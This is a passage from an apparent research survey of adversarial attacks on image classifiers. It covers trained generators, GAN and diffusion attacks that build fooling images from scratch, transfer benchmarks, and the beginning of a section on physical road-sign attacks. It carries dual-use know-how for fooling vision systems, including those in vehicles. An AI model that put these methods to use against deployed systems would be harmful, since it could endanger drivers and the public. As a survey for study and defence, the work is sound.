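Training a generator becomes worthwhile almost immediately when the alternative is slow optimisation. It is rarely worthwhile when the alternative is a gradient method on small images of digits, unless the attacker needs millions of images or has lost access to the target model. The generator's speed advantage also varies between papers. In AT-GAN's timings, the generator took 0.2 seconds per 1,000 images and the fast gradient sign method took 0.3, whereas AdvGAN's generator was at least six times as fast as that method.

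A generator saves more time over an iterative attack when the target network is large, because each gradient step of the iterative attack runs that network forwards and backwards. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) trained a generator without a discriminator to alter AI-made pictures so that detectors classify them as real photographs. Training took under 2.5 hours on average, and each picture then took 13 milliseconds. Against a large detector called D³, an iterative attack needed 15.78 seconds per picture, so the generator took less total time, including training, after 608 pictures. Against the smaller detector GramNet, the same attack needed 0.37 seconds per picture, and the generator became faster overall only after 7,956 pictures.

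The results for face images are similar. Merrigan and Smeaton's generator took about 0.024 seconds per image, compared with 8 seconds for Fawkes, an existing tool that alters each photograph separately. Each 20-minute epoch of training took as long as running Fawkes on 150 photographs.

Speed matters most for live video. Lu and colleagues timed three attacks on ResNet-18 using an older graphics card, the GTX 1080. AdvGAN processed 60.9 images per second, compared with 11.5 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.43 for PGD, so only AdvGAN could keep up with a camera that records 30 frames a second. It also used about half as much graphics memory as the other two because it does not have to store gradients. However, an attacker could use that speed only after getting into the path between the camera and the classifier. Someone who wants to put one sticker on one sign can let an optimiser run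 overnight, so speed matters little. Defenders are the more obvious users of a fast generator, because adversarial training needs huge numbers of attacked images.

### What happened against defended models

Xiao and colleagues claimed that AdvGAN does better than other attacks against defended classifiers. As they acknowledged, they tested this with a weak attacker, who did not know that a defence existed and trained the generator on the undefended version of each model. They then tried the resulting images on versions of the model that had gone through one of three kinds of adversarial training.

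AdvGAN's success rate fell from more than 94% to 5.6–18.7% on MNIST and 13.9–29.5% on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method had success rates of 1.6–9.0% on MNIST and 4.7–22.8% on CIFAR-10, and optimisation's were about as low. AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was MNIST model B with iterative adversarial training, where the fast gradient sign method succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%.

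Most of these defended models therefore resisted at least four attacks in five, even when AdvGAN was the most successful of the three attacks. If the success rates count every wrong answer, they also include mistakes the models would have made without an attack, and adversarial training usually makes these more common by lowering accuracy on clean images. That could explain why all three attacks had their highest success rates against CIFAR-10 models with iterative adversarial training, which is normally the strongest of the three defences.

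The comparison also left out PGD. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* included it. On six defended CIFAR-10 models, AdvGAN succeeded 9.0% to 10.2% of the time and PGD 8.1% to 11.4%, with PGD ahead on four. On defended digit models, PGD did clearly better than AdvGAN on one network and clearly worse on the other. The CIFAR-10 success rates for both attacks are again close to 10%, the share of images that already belong to the target class.

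The abstract of the AdvGAN paper reports first place "with 92.76% accuracy" in a public contest for black-box attacks on digits. This is the best-known figure for AdvGAN, and it is easy to misread. It is the accuracy that the attacked network kept, so a lower figure meant a better attack. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, had published the code and architecture of a defended network, kept its weights secret, and invited people to submit altered copies of the 10,000 test digits with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. They ranked the entries by the network's remaining accuracy.

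The 92.76% is therefore the defended model's accuracy. The network misread 7.24% of AdvGAN's digits, including any it would have misread without an attack. The second most effective attack, a PGD attack on three other defended copies of the network, left it with 93.54% accuracy, or 78 more correct digits in 10,000.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked the contest's public network with full access to its weights. AdvGAN reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93%, against 93.66% for PGD. However, PGD's results depend on how much computation the attack uses. After Madry and colleagues released the secret network's weights in October 2017, 100 steps of PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 92.52%, and the same attack with 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62%. By August 2021, the best contest entry had reduced it to 88.00%. The public and secret networks have different weights, so their scores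 are not directly comparable, but a lead of less than five points over a single PGD setting is weak evidence that a trained generator is the stronger attack.

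## Can a generative network make an adversarial image without starting from a real one?

Yes. An attacker can train a generator on pictures of road signs, have it produce a new stop sign, and adjust the image until the target model misclassifies it. AdvGAN and similar methods start from a photograph and add a limited change, but *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that needs no starting photograph. Its motivating example is an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a specially made one, perhaps smaller or in a different font. The replacement does not have to closely match the original, because drivers would still stop at it.

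Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label people give an image, and $f(x)$ the label the target model gives it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

$$\{x\in\mathcal{O}: o(x)\ne f(x)\}.$$

This definition requires no original image and sets no limit $\epsilon$. It covers perturbed photographs that look realistic. It also covers ordinary mistakes, such as a misread muddy sign, because it leaves out intent. In practice, an unrestricted attack is a deliberate search for realistic images that the classifier gets wrong.

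### What fixes the true class?

In a perturbation attack, the true class comes from the original image. A stop sign whose pixels have changed by two grey levels is still a stop sign, so nobody has to check its label. A generated image has no original, so the attacker has only the class that the generator was asked to draw. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), which applies the idea to false detections, states the necessary assumption that a perfect GAN always produces a natural image of the requested class.

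Generators sometimes draw something other than what was requested, and an attack tends to select those failures. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time, and the target classifier misreads 2% of well-drawn digits. Among 10,000 images, about 100 will show the wrong digit and about 200 will be misread. An attacker who keeps every image on which the classifier disagrees with the requested label will have about 300, and in about a third of them the classifier will be right. An optimiser can make this worse, since an easy way to make the classifier answer "8" is to turn the requested 3 into a real 8.

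The experiment therefore has to include human labelling. An image should count as a success only if the classifier gets it wrong and people still see the intended class.

### Searching around a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, took an intermediate approach. They started from a real image but searched among latent codes instead of pixels. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images, then added an inverter $I$, a network that works backwards from an image to a latent code. Its training rewarded it when $G(I(x))$ came out close to $x$, and $I(G(z))$ close to $z$. The attack looks for

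$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\|z-I(x)\|\quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(z))\ne f(x),$$

and it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inverter on a real image to get its latent code.
2. Draw 5,000 random codes close to that one and generate an image from each.
3. Submit the images to the classifier. If every label is unchanged, widen the search by 0.01 and draw another 5,000.
4. When some labels change, keep the image whose code is closest to the starting point.

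The attacker needs only the classifier's labels, so the method works even on a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees that has no gradients. But it uses many queries. For the random forest, the average distance to an adversarial digit was 1.24, which at this step size means about 124 rounds and 620,000 queries. A version that searches coarsely and then finely was about four times as fast. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) later adapted latent search to StyleGAN2, a high-quality image generator, with a much greater focus on limiting queries.

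Because the search continues until a label changes, Zhao and colleagues reported the distance travelled instead of a success rate. On 100 test digits, the average distance needed to fool the classifier was 1.61 for a small neural network that was 98.71% accurate and 1.24 for the random forest, which was 90.45% accurate. They proposed using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data.

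Zhao and colleagues offer little evidence about what people saw. They chose 20 digits and collected 13 responses to each question. People said the adversarial digits looked handwritten in 88% of responses for the random forest and 71% for the neural network. They also found the changes more natural than those made by the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time. But the researchers did not ask which digit people saw, so they could not measure how often people agreed with the intended label.

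That omission matters, as Zhao and colleagues' experiment with photographs of churches and towers shows. To make a classifier output "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. If the changed picture contains a tower, the label "tower" is not really a mistake. They acknowledged that they assumed small changes to the code preserve the class, and that large changes may not.

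### Searching from a class label

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN). Its generator takes a latent code $z$ and a class label $y$, and an extra classifier $A$ learns to label real and generated images. The generator is trained to produce images that $A$ labels as $y$.

The attacker then fixes the generator and searches for a code. Let $y_s$ be the class people should see and $y_t$ the class the target model should output. The search starts from a random code $z^0$ and minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

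$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}}+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The fooling term is $-\log f(y_t\mid G(z,y_s))$ and the auxiliary term is $-\log A(y_s\mid G(z,y_s))$, where $f(y\mid x)$ and $A(y\mid x)$ are the values the two classifiers give to class $y$. For the distance term, the program measures how far each entry of the code has moved from its starting value, subtracts an allowance $\epsilon$, sets negative results to zero, and averages the results.

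The fooling term falls as the target model becomes more confident in the wrong class. The distance term keeps the latent code near its random starting point, because otherwise every search for a given class might end at the same image. Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the latent code can move, not how much the pixels can change.

The auxiliary term discourages the generator from drawing the wrong class. Suppose the search finds a "stop sign" that the target model classifies as "speed limit" with a value of 0.9. The fooling term is then only 0.11. If the image actually shows a speed limit sign, $A$ might give "stop" a value of 0.02, which adds 3.9 to the loss when $\lambda_2=1$. However, $A$ is also a neural network, and *AT-GAN* points out that its agreement does not guarantee a realistic image, so people still need to check the images.

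Song and colleagues showed each image to five online workers and took the majority label. Workers could also answer "N/A" if the image did not look like it belonged to any class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority label was correct 99.6% of the time, so the procedure was reliable.

They first attacked two digit classifiers that had certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 misread images of each digit. The table compares the guarantees with the workers' answers.

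| Certified defence | Highest possible success rate for perturbations up to 0.1 | Generated images that people labelled as intended | Same, digit 1 only | Same, digit 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% | 48.3% | 96.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% | 96.3% |

Song and colleagues describe 86.6% and 88.8% as success rates, but they counted only images that the classifier had already misread. The figures therefore measure how often people agreed with the intended label, not how often a search fails. Misread images are not necessarily hard to find. Kolter and Wong's network misreads 1.8% of ordinary test digits, so a perfect generator would produce a misread digit about once in every 56 attempts without any search.

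Agreement on the digit 1 is probably low because the digit is a single stroke, and there may be few ways to alter it much without making it look like something else.

### Why a proof about small perturbations does not cover these images

A certificate proves that no perturbation within $\epsilon$ will change the label the classifier gives to one particular image. Kolter and Wong's network has such a certificate for 94.2% of the test digits at $\epsilon=0.1$, so an attacker who has to stay within that limit can succeed on at most 5.8%.

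A newly drawn digit is usually far outside all these small regions. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel changes the image by nearly 1 in $L_\infty$ distance, ten times the limit. The proof remains correct, and Song and colleagues say they have not broken the defence, because they allow the attacker to do something the defence was not meant to prevent.

A certificate computed for the generated image itself would prove only that small changes to the image don't change its label, not that the label is correct. If the network classifies a generated 0 as a 7, the certificate would guarantee that it also classifies slightly altered copies as a 7.

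An attacker could instead perturb a real image without limiting the size of the change. Song and colleagues let PGD make larger changes until it fooled the two networks 86.0% and 83.5% of the time, which took perturbations of 0.31 and 0.2. When they paired each altered digit with a real one, people identified the altered one in 92.9% and 87.6% of cases, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the GAN's digits. People could read the generated digits but recognised them as synthetic more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

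### Generating an image and a perturbation together

Song and colleagues also combined the two kinds of attack, using

$$x=G(z,y_s)+\epsilon\tanh(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is an array of numbers the size of the image. The function $\tanh$ stays between $-1$ and 1, so the added noise never exceeds $\epsilon$. The attacker searches for $z$ and $\tau$ at the same time. If a list of test images replaces the generator and $z$ simply selects one, the method becomes much like an ordinary perturbation attack.

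They tested both versions as targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers of MNIST digits, photographed house numbers (SVHN) and faces labelled male or female (CelebA).

| | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, small perturbations, untargeted | 10.4% | 59.9% | 20.5% |
| Generated image | 85.2% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Generated image plus noise | 85.0% | 91.6% | 86.7% |
| Noise limit | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

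The PGD row cannot be compared directly with the others because it shows how often a small perturbation fooled the classifier, while the generated-image rows show how often people confirmed the intended class. Still, adversarial training clearly did not prevent the searches from finding many recognisable images that the classifier misread. Like a certificate, adversarial training focuses on images close to existing ones.

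Song and colleagues found that adding noise made no consistent difference against the network under attack, but it helped the images fool other networks. They made digits to fool the adversarially trained MNIST network, then showed them to a network of the same design with ordinary training. That network correctly read 95.1% of the digits made without noise and 78.3% of those made with it. Most of the digits made without noise therefore seem to have exploited peculiarities of one trained network.

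Both versions require a new search for every image. *AT-GAN* moves that work into training, so that the generator itself produces the adversarial digits.

### Diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise the network predicts. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) applies this technique to laser scanner data. Its reason for using a diffusion model instead of a GAN is the usual one, that diffusion models generate images better.

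Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, used one to build adversarial images from scratch. The model receives the class that people should see, and after each denoising step the attack adds a small push towards the wrong class $y_t$:

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log f(y_t\mid x_{t-1}).$$

The subscript counts the remaining steps, $\sigma_t$ is the amount of randomness in the step, and $s$ sets the strength of the push. Once the image is complete, the attack uses the target model's gradient to adjust the starting noise and runs the process again. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used five rounds of 200 steps. They didn't need to retrain the existing diffusion model, but they needed the target model's gradients throughout. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also adds the target model's gradient at each step.

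Other diffusion attacks begin with a photograph, so they are unrestricted only in the sense that they have no limit on pixel changes. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes DiffAttack, which partly converts the photograph back into noise and then optimises that noisy version for 30 rounds. One loss makes a surrogate classifier give the wrong answer, another spreads out the diffusion model's attention so that it no longer links the class name to the object, and a third keeps the layout close to the original.

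Image quality depends heavily on how far the attack goes back towards noise. Chen and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Their clean photographs scored 57.8 against a larger reference set. Going back five steps with all the safeguards gave 62.3, and going back ten steps without them gave 97.9.

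*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) retrains part of the diffusion model for each photograph. It updates the weights 100 times to fool a surrogate while keeping the output close to the original, then adds a little noise to the photograph and removes it with the altered model. The resulting images fooled seven unseen classifiers 75.3% of the time on average, against 62.3% for DiffAttack. Both figures include the classifiers' ordinary mistakes, about 10% on the clean images.

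### Do diffusion models suit the task better than GANs?

Dai and colleagues argue that diffusion models are better suited to this than GANs. A GAN's generator learns to handle random latent codes, not codes that an attacker has deliberately altered. The code is also short, so a small change can distort the image or turn it into a picture of the target class. A diffusion model spreads the attacker's change over many steps and applies it to a much larger array of numbers.

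The argument is plausible, and the ImageNet results favour diffusion, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears. The table compares two versions of AdvDiff with Song and colleagues' search, which uses the generator BigGAN. All the attacks targeted the classifier ResNet-50. The arrows run from the generator's ordinary output to its adversarial output. The Inception score is higher when the classifier Inception v3 assigns each image to a class confidently and the images cover a wide range of classes.

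| | BigGAN search | AdvDiff, towards a wrong class | AdvDiff, away from the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 19.3 → 25.4 | 12.3 → 16.2 | 12.3 → 22.8 |
| Inception score (higher is better) | 250.3 → 129.4 | 385.5 → 343.8 | 385.5 → 220.8 |
| Success on ResNet-50 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Success on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Success on Inception v3, using the same images | 35.3% | 14.9% | 42.7% |
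| Seconds per image | 11.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

AdvDiff's images have the better FID, but the attack worsened the score by about 31% for both BigGAN and the standard version of AdvDiff. AdvDiff's advantage on this measure therefore comes from starting with a better image generator.

The Inception score seems to give a different result, but transfer affects it heavily, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. An image that fools Inception v3 can lower the score even if it looks perfect to a person. The score fell 48% for BigGAN and only 11% for standard AdvDiff, but the BigGAN images fooled Inception v3 more than twice as often. The version of AdvDiff that transferred well lost 43%, nearly as much as BigGAN.

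Human judgements are available only for digits. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out digits that had turned into a different class, and they did so in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. In Song and colleagues' own experiments, however, people rejected only 11% to 15% of the GAN's digits, close to the 10% for AdvDiff in Dai and colleagues' study. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different target networks and instructions, but the GAN's weakness may be largely due to how each group set it up. Road signs have simple, standardised shapes, more like digits than ImageNet photographs, so a GAN may be good enough for them.

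Xue and colleagues give another reason to prefer diffusion models. They expect these models to capture the robust features that transfer between classifiers, because researchers have proved robustness guarantees for diffusion models but not for GANs. The lack of a proof is weak evidence that GANs miss these features, and Xue and colleagues did not test a GAN attack.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, AdvDiff was slightly faster than the GAN search, although they also list slow generation as a disadvantage of diffusion. The GAN search loses its speed advantage because a GAN generates an image in one pass, but a latent search repeats that pass many times. A trained generator such as AdvGAN needs no search and takes a tiny fraction of a second. Dai and colleagues also timed DiffAttack at 28.2 seconds per image and AutoAttack, a standard set of perturbation attacks, at 0.5. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and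 colleagues, 2025) reduced the denoising steps from the usual hundreds to between 3 and 20, which made its attack ten times as fast as earlier diffusion attacks.

Images with better automatic quality scores can also fail to fool people. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 people rate real and attacked photographs from $-2$ (definitely modified) to $+2$ (definitely real). They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion, all against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They treated attacked and real photographs as equivalent if their ratings differed by at most 0.2, and every attack exceeded that limit by a wide margin. DiffAttack's images averaged $-1.39$, compared with 1.00 for the real photographs in the same test. A simple colour shift from 2018 did better, at $-1.06$. The attack that people rated worst had the best overall score on automatic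 quality measures, which casts doubt on FID-style comparisons between GANs and diffusion models.

The robust target probably forced all six attacks to make larger changes than usual, and the participants were looking for signs of editing. Their ratings also do not show that anyone misidentified what an image showed. A driver could notice that a stop sign looks odd and still stop. The study did not include images made from scratch, so its results cannot be used to compare AdvDiff with a GAN.

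The most convincing attack, a diffusion method called AdvPP, averaged $-0.52$ but fooled the classifier on only 8.1% of the photographs. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same conflict between visual consistency and attack strength from the attacker's side, where an optimiser may reduce image quality to raise the success rate.

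## How well do trained generators do against models the attacker has not seen?

The best trained generators fool unseen convolutional networks on nearly every image. They are less effective against vision transformers and have almost no effect on adversarially trained models. Transfer to unseen models matters for vehicles because an attacker can rarely get the weights of the target car's camera network and has to rely on a surrogate model.

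### Why perturbations transfer

Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to brittle patterns in the data that different networks learn. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for shared features inside the networks. For many filters in several convolutional networks, they computed the image that activates the filter most strongly. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, and filters near the output responded to whole objects, which vary with the task. Filters in the middle layers responded to textures, which looked alike across networks. The middle layers of different networks typically scored above 0.75 on CKA, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation that disrupts these textures in one network is therefore likely to disrupt them in another.

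An attack computed for a single image can fool the network it was computed on and still fail against others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the iterated gradient sign attack on a ResNet-50. The altered images fooled that network 99.6% of the time, but they fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. They fooled ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into tiles and relates them to one another, 7.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the surrogate, the network used to compute the attack.

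A generator has less room to overfit in this way. It uses one set of weights for tens of thousands of training images, so a pattern that works on only one photograph does little to reduce the training loss. This cannot fully explain why some generators transfer well, because Baluja and Fischer's generators had the same constraint and still transferred poorly. A pattern can work on every image and still depend on one network, so the training loss also has to steer the generator towards features that networks share.

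### What the generators learn to attack

Nakka and Salzmann's method, LTP, ignores the surrogate's output altogether. The generator produces an altered image, and the program clips it to within $\epsilon$ of the original to give $\hat x$. Both images then go through a frozen classifier as far as a middle layer $\ell$, and training changes the generator's weights to maximise

$$\|f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(\hat x)\|_2^2,$$

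the squared distance between the two sets of activations. They tried about five layers per network and found that the best one did not depend on which model they later attacked. With a limit of 10/255, LTP changed the labels of unseen ImageNet classifiers on 86.8% of images on average, compared with 73.5% for Poursaeed and colleagues' generators.

*NAT* (2025) found that LTP's generator mostly disrupts a few neurons that represent similar concepts and leaves most of the others alone. NAT addresses this weakness by training generators against individual neurons.

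An older method, CDTP, does use the classifier's output. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the logits of the attacked image, $a'$, with those of the original, $a$. Their generator learns to raise the "relativistic" loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}},$$

where $y$ is the class of the original. Suppose an unaltered stop sign gets logits of 10 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". Before the perturbation has any effect, the slope of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the "stop" logit is only about 0.0005 in size, because the classifier is nearly certain. In the relativistic loss all three differences are zero, the fraction is one third, and the slope is 0.67. The generator gets a usable training signal from the start.

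When a generator was trained on paintings against ResNet-152, the relativistic loss raised the share of labels it changed from 66% to 75% on DenseNet-121 and from 79% to 87% on VGG-16. But when Nakka and Salzmann used a surrogate that diagnoses chest X-rays, CDTP, which uses this loss, changed only 50.0% of labels on ordinary photographs, while Poursaeed and colleagues' generators changed 59.0%.

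Naseer and colleagues ran a similar X-ray test and included a Gaussian noise baseline, which many comparisons lack. At a limit of 16/255, a generator trained on comics against the X-ray network changed 50.4% of DenseNet-121's labels, while the noise changed 23.3%, so part of any success rate at this limit is damage that random noise would also do.

*GE-AdvGAN* keeps AdvGAN's generator, discriminator and three losses and replaces only the gradient of the fooling loss. In each training round, the program

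1. makes several noisy copies of the attacked image;
2. converts each copy into frequencies, multiplies each frequency by a random factor near 1, and converts it back;
3. averages the surrogate's gradients over the copies and keeps only the signs.

Networks are sensitive to different frequencies, so *GE-AdvGAN* uses the average to favour directions that do not depend on one network's sensitivities.

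### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They ran the attacks against four convolutional networks and four transformers, all undefended, and against five defences: an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image), and three methods that try to clean the image first.

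The table shows their averages over all 13 models, next to averages calculated from their results for two groups of networks. The convolutional group leaves out ResNet-50, the default surrogate.

| Attack | All 13 models | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 75.1% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| CDTP | 69.6% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 42.1% |
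| DSVA | 58.5% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 52.2% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 41.2% |
| DiffAttack | 48.2% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 45.7% |
| ADA | 44.1% | 82.0% | 32.2% | 38.4% |
| FAP | 42.8% | 59.4% | 26.9% | 41.8% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 27.7% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum | 38.3% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 70.8% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 60.9% |

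Wang and colleagues call the attacks in the first seven rows generation-based, but not all of them are trained generators. DiffAttack optimises each photograph separately with a diffusion model, and FAP, from their description, also optimises the perturbation directly. These two have the lowest success rates of the seven on the convolutional networks.

On average, LTP scores 37 points higher than the momentum attack, which carries part of each gradient step into the next. But the strongest attacks that work on one image at a time do better than any generator. One of them, DRA, first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class, and then attacks that surrogate. Another, OPS, computes its gradients over many transformed and randomly disturbed copies of the image. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across categories can mislead, partly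 because attackers can combine the methods. Generators are also much faster per image.

Transformers are harder for every generator in the table to fool, but the results vary widely from one transformer to another, which the average doesn't show. LTP fooled Visformer 98.4% of the time and ViT 53.5%. DSVA did slightly better on ViT, at 56.3%, probably because it trains its generator on features from two transformers, one that captures overall structure and one that captures local texture. GE-AdvGAN fooled ViT only 18.1% of the time.

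### Reading the table critically

The overall averages include ResNet-50, which favours attacks computed on it. Without that network, the iterated gradient attack falls from 27.7% to 21.7%.

It is less clear which surrogate each generator used. Wang and colleagues name ResNet-50 as the default, but GE-AdvGAN, DSVA and ADA fooled ResNet-50 only 68% to 72% of the time, compared with about 90% for VGG-16. An attack usually does best on the network it trained against, so these three probably trained against a different network. The original experiments with CDTP and LTP did not train against ResNet-50 either.

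The choice of network to train against could change the ranking. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests, an LTP generator trained against VGG-16 fooled the other four networks 71.6% of the time, while one trained against DenseNet-121 did so 94.9% of the time. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between LTP and GE-AdvGAN in the benchmark.

The column for the adversarially trained model is even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, including mistakes the model would have made without an attack, and their tables have no row for unaltered images. The lowest success rate against this model among all the untargeted attacks they tested is 38.4%, and even the weak iterated attack reaches 39.7%. Most likely, the model misclassifies somewhat under 40% of these photographs without any attack, in which case LTP would add only a few percentage points to the error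 rate.

Nakka and Salzmann's results support this, because they measured the clean error separately. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 53.7% of ordinary photographs, and LTP raised the error by 3.3 points. The benchmark would count all of these errors as successful attacks, for a success rate of 57%. DRA's 70.8% and OPS's 60.9% are too high to explain this way, so the model has weaknesses that transfer attacks can exploit.

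Longer training does not necessarily help a generator fool models the attacker has not seen. Naseer and colleagues observed that as training went on, their generator got better at fooling a normally trained network but worse at fooling an adversarially trained version of it. They concluded that the two kinds of network rely on different features.

### Does the discriminator help?

Papers on these attacks often use "discriminator" for something other than a GAN's discriminator. Naseer and colleagues, Nakka and Salzmann, and *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (2022) all use it for the frozen surrogate classifier, and Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the usual GAN framework. A frozen classifier does not train against the generator or estimate whether an image is real, so LTP and CDTP do not involve the adversarial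 training of a GAN. Wang and colleagues' descriptions and the original papers clearly tie only one of the top seven attacks in the table, the fourth-placed GE-AdvGAN, to a discriminator like AdvGAN's.

The AdvGAN family offers a better comparison, because its members share the GAN part. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (2024) tests more ways of editing the gradient that trains the generator to fool a model. It reports an average success rate 47.8 points above AdvGAN's and 5.9 above GE-AdvGAN's. The discriminator can't explain these gains, because they come from changing something else. The figures don't show how the attacks would do without it, though, so it may still help or hurt slightly.

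Attacks that use an image generator can also transfer poorly, as DiffAttack did in tests reported in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026). The paper's own attack optimises each image's code in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. In the same tests, this attack's success rate averaged 98.4% with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The paper's explanation is that changes to the code produce smooth, large-scale patterns, which disrupt features that convolutional networks and transformers share.

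Discriminators can help attacks transfer when they measure something other than realism. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) trains one discriminator on labels and another on internal features, to push the attacked images towards the distribution of the target class. It reports a 95.13% targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 with a generator trained against VGG-19.

### Choosing the wrong answer

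Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones because they have to make the unseen network output a particular class, rather than just disrupt features that the networks share. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, point out that the boundaries between classes change from one model to the next. Their generator, TTP, therefore matches the surrogate's outputs on attacked images to its outputs on real images of the target class. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP succeeded 32.63% of the time against WideResNet, a stronger network.

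In the targeted test of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, TTP had an average success rate of 29.9% and M3D 46.8%. M3D trains its generator against two classifiers at once and reduces the disagreement between them, so the generator relies less on the quirks of either. AIM, which Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) designed to add visual content from a second image, averaged 23.2%. The adversarially trained model gave the attacker's chosen class at most 0.2% of the time for all three generators. This is further evidence that most of the 40% in the untargeted test was ordinary error, since random mistakes rarely land on one chosen class out of a thousand.

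*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model for many target classes instead of a separate generator for each. A pretrained diffusion model first moves the photograph part of the way towards noise. A fine-tuned copy, which also receives the target class, then brings it back, and the program clips the result to within 16/255 of the original. Fine-tuning trains the copy to produce images that the surrogate classifies as the target class. Once fine-tuning is done, the attack needs no gradients from any classifier. The method has no discriminator.

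The table gives average targeted success on six unseen networks, over eight target classes, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | One model for all classes | One model per class |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Flow | 73.96% | 76.79% |
| CGNC, an earlier multi-class generator | 52.80% | 70.00% |
| TTP | not applicable | 31.14% |

Dual-Flow leads CGNC by 21 points when one model handles every class, but by only 7 when each class has its own model. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from the larger capacity of a diffusion model, which can store many attacks. All six unseen networks are convolutional, so these averages don't measure performance against transformers.

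Chen, Sun and colleagues also report that attacks that work on one image at a time averaged no more than 4.3% in the same test, but most of the attacks they chose are old. In Wang and colleagues' targeted benchmark, the best attack of this kind was L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step. It averaged 56.6%, ahead of M3D.

### From classifiers to detectors

A car's camera system has to find a sign before it can read it, so transfer from classifiers to object detectors also matters. Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP's generators only against image classifiers, then tested them on four versions of the detector SSD with a limit of 16/255. Without an attack, the detectors had a mean average precision of 62.7 out of 100, a measure of how well they find and label objects. LTP reduced it to 9.3 with generators trained on ImageNet photographs and to 10.0 with generators trained on comics.

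The drop is probably too large for noise alone to explain, although the comparison has no random-noise baseline. The perturbation also covers the entire picture, but on a road an attacker can usually alter only the sign or something near it.

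## How are generated attacks made to work on a real road?

To make a pattern work outdoors, an attacker computes it for many views of the sign at once, confines it to a surface they can reach, and favours colours that a printer can reproduce. Researchers developed these techniques mostly in 2017 and 2018, for attacks that optimise one pattern at a time. Two GAN methods then adopted parts of them. PS-GAN generates scribble-like stickers for road signs, and PhysGAN generates a roadside advertisement that misleads a network trained to steer a car.

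### Why faint noise fails outdoors

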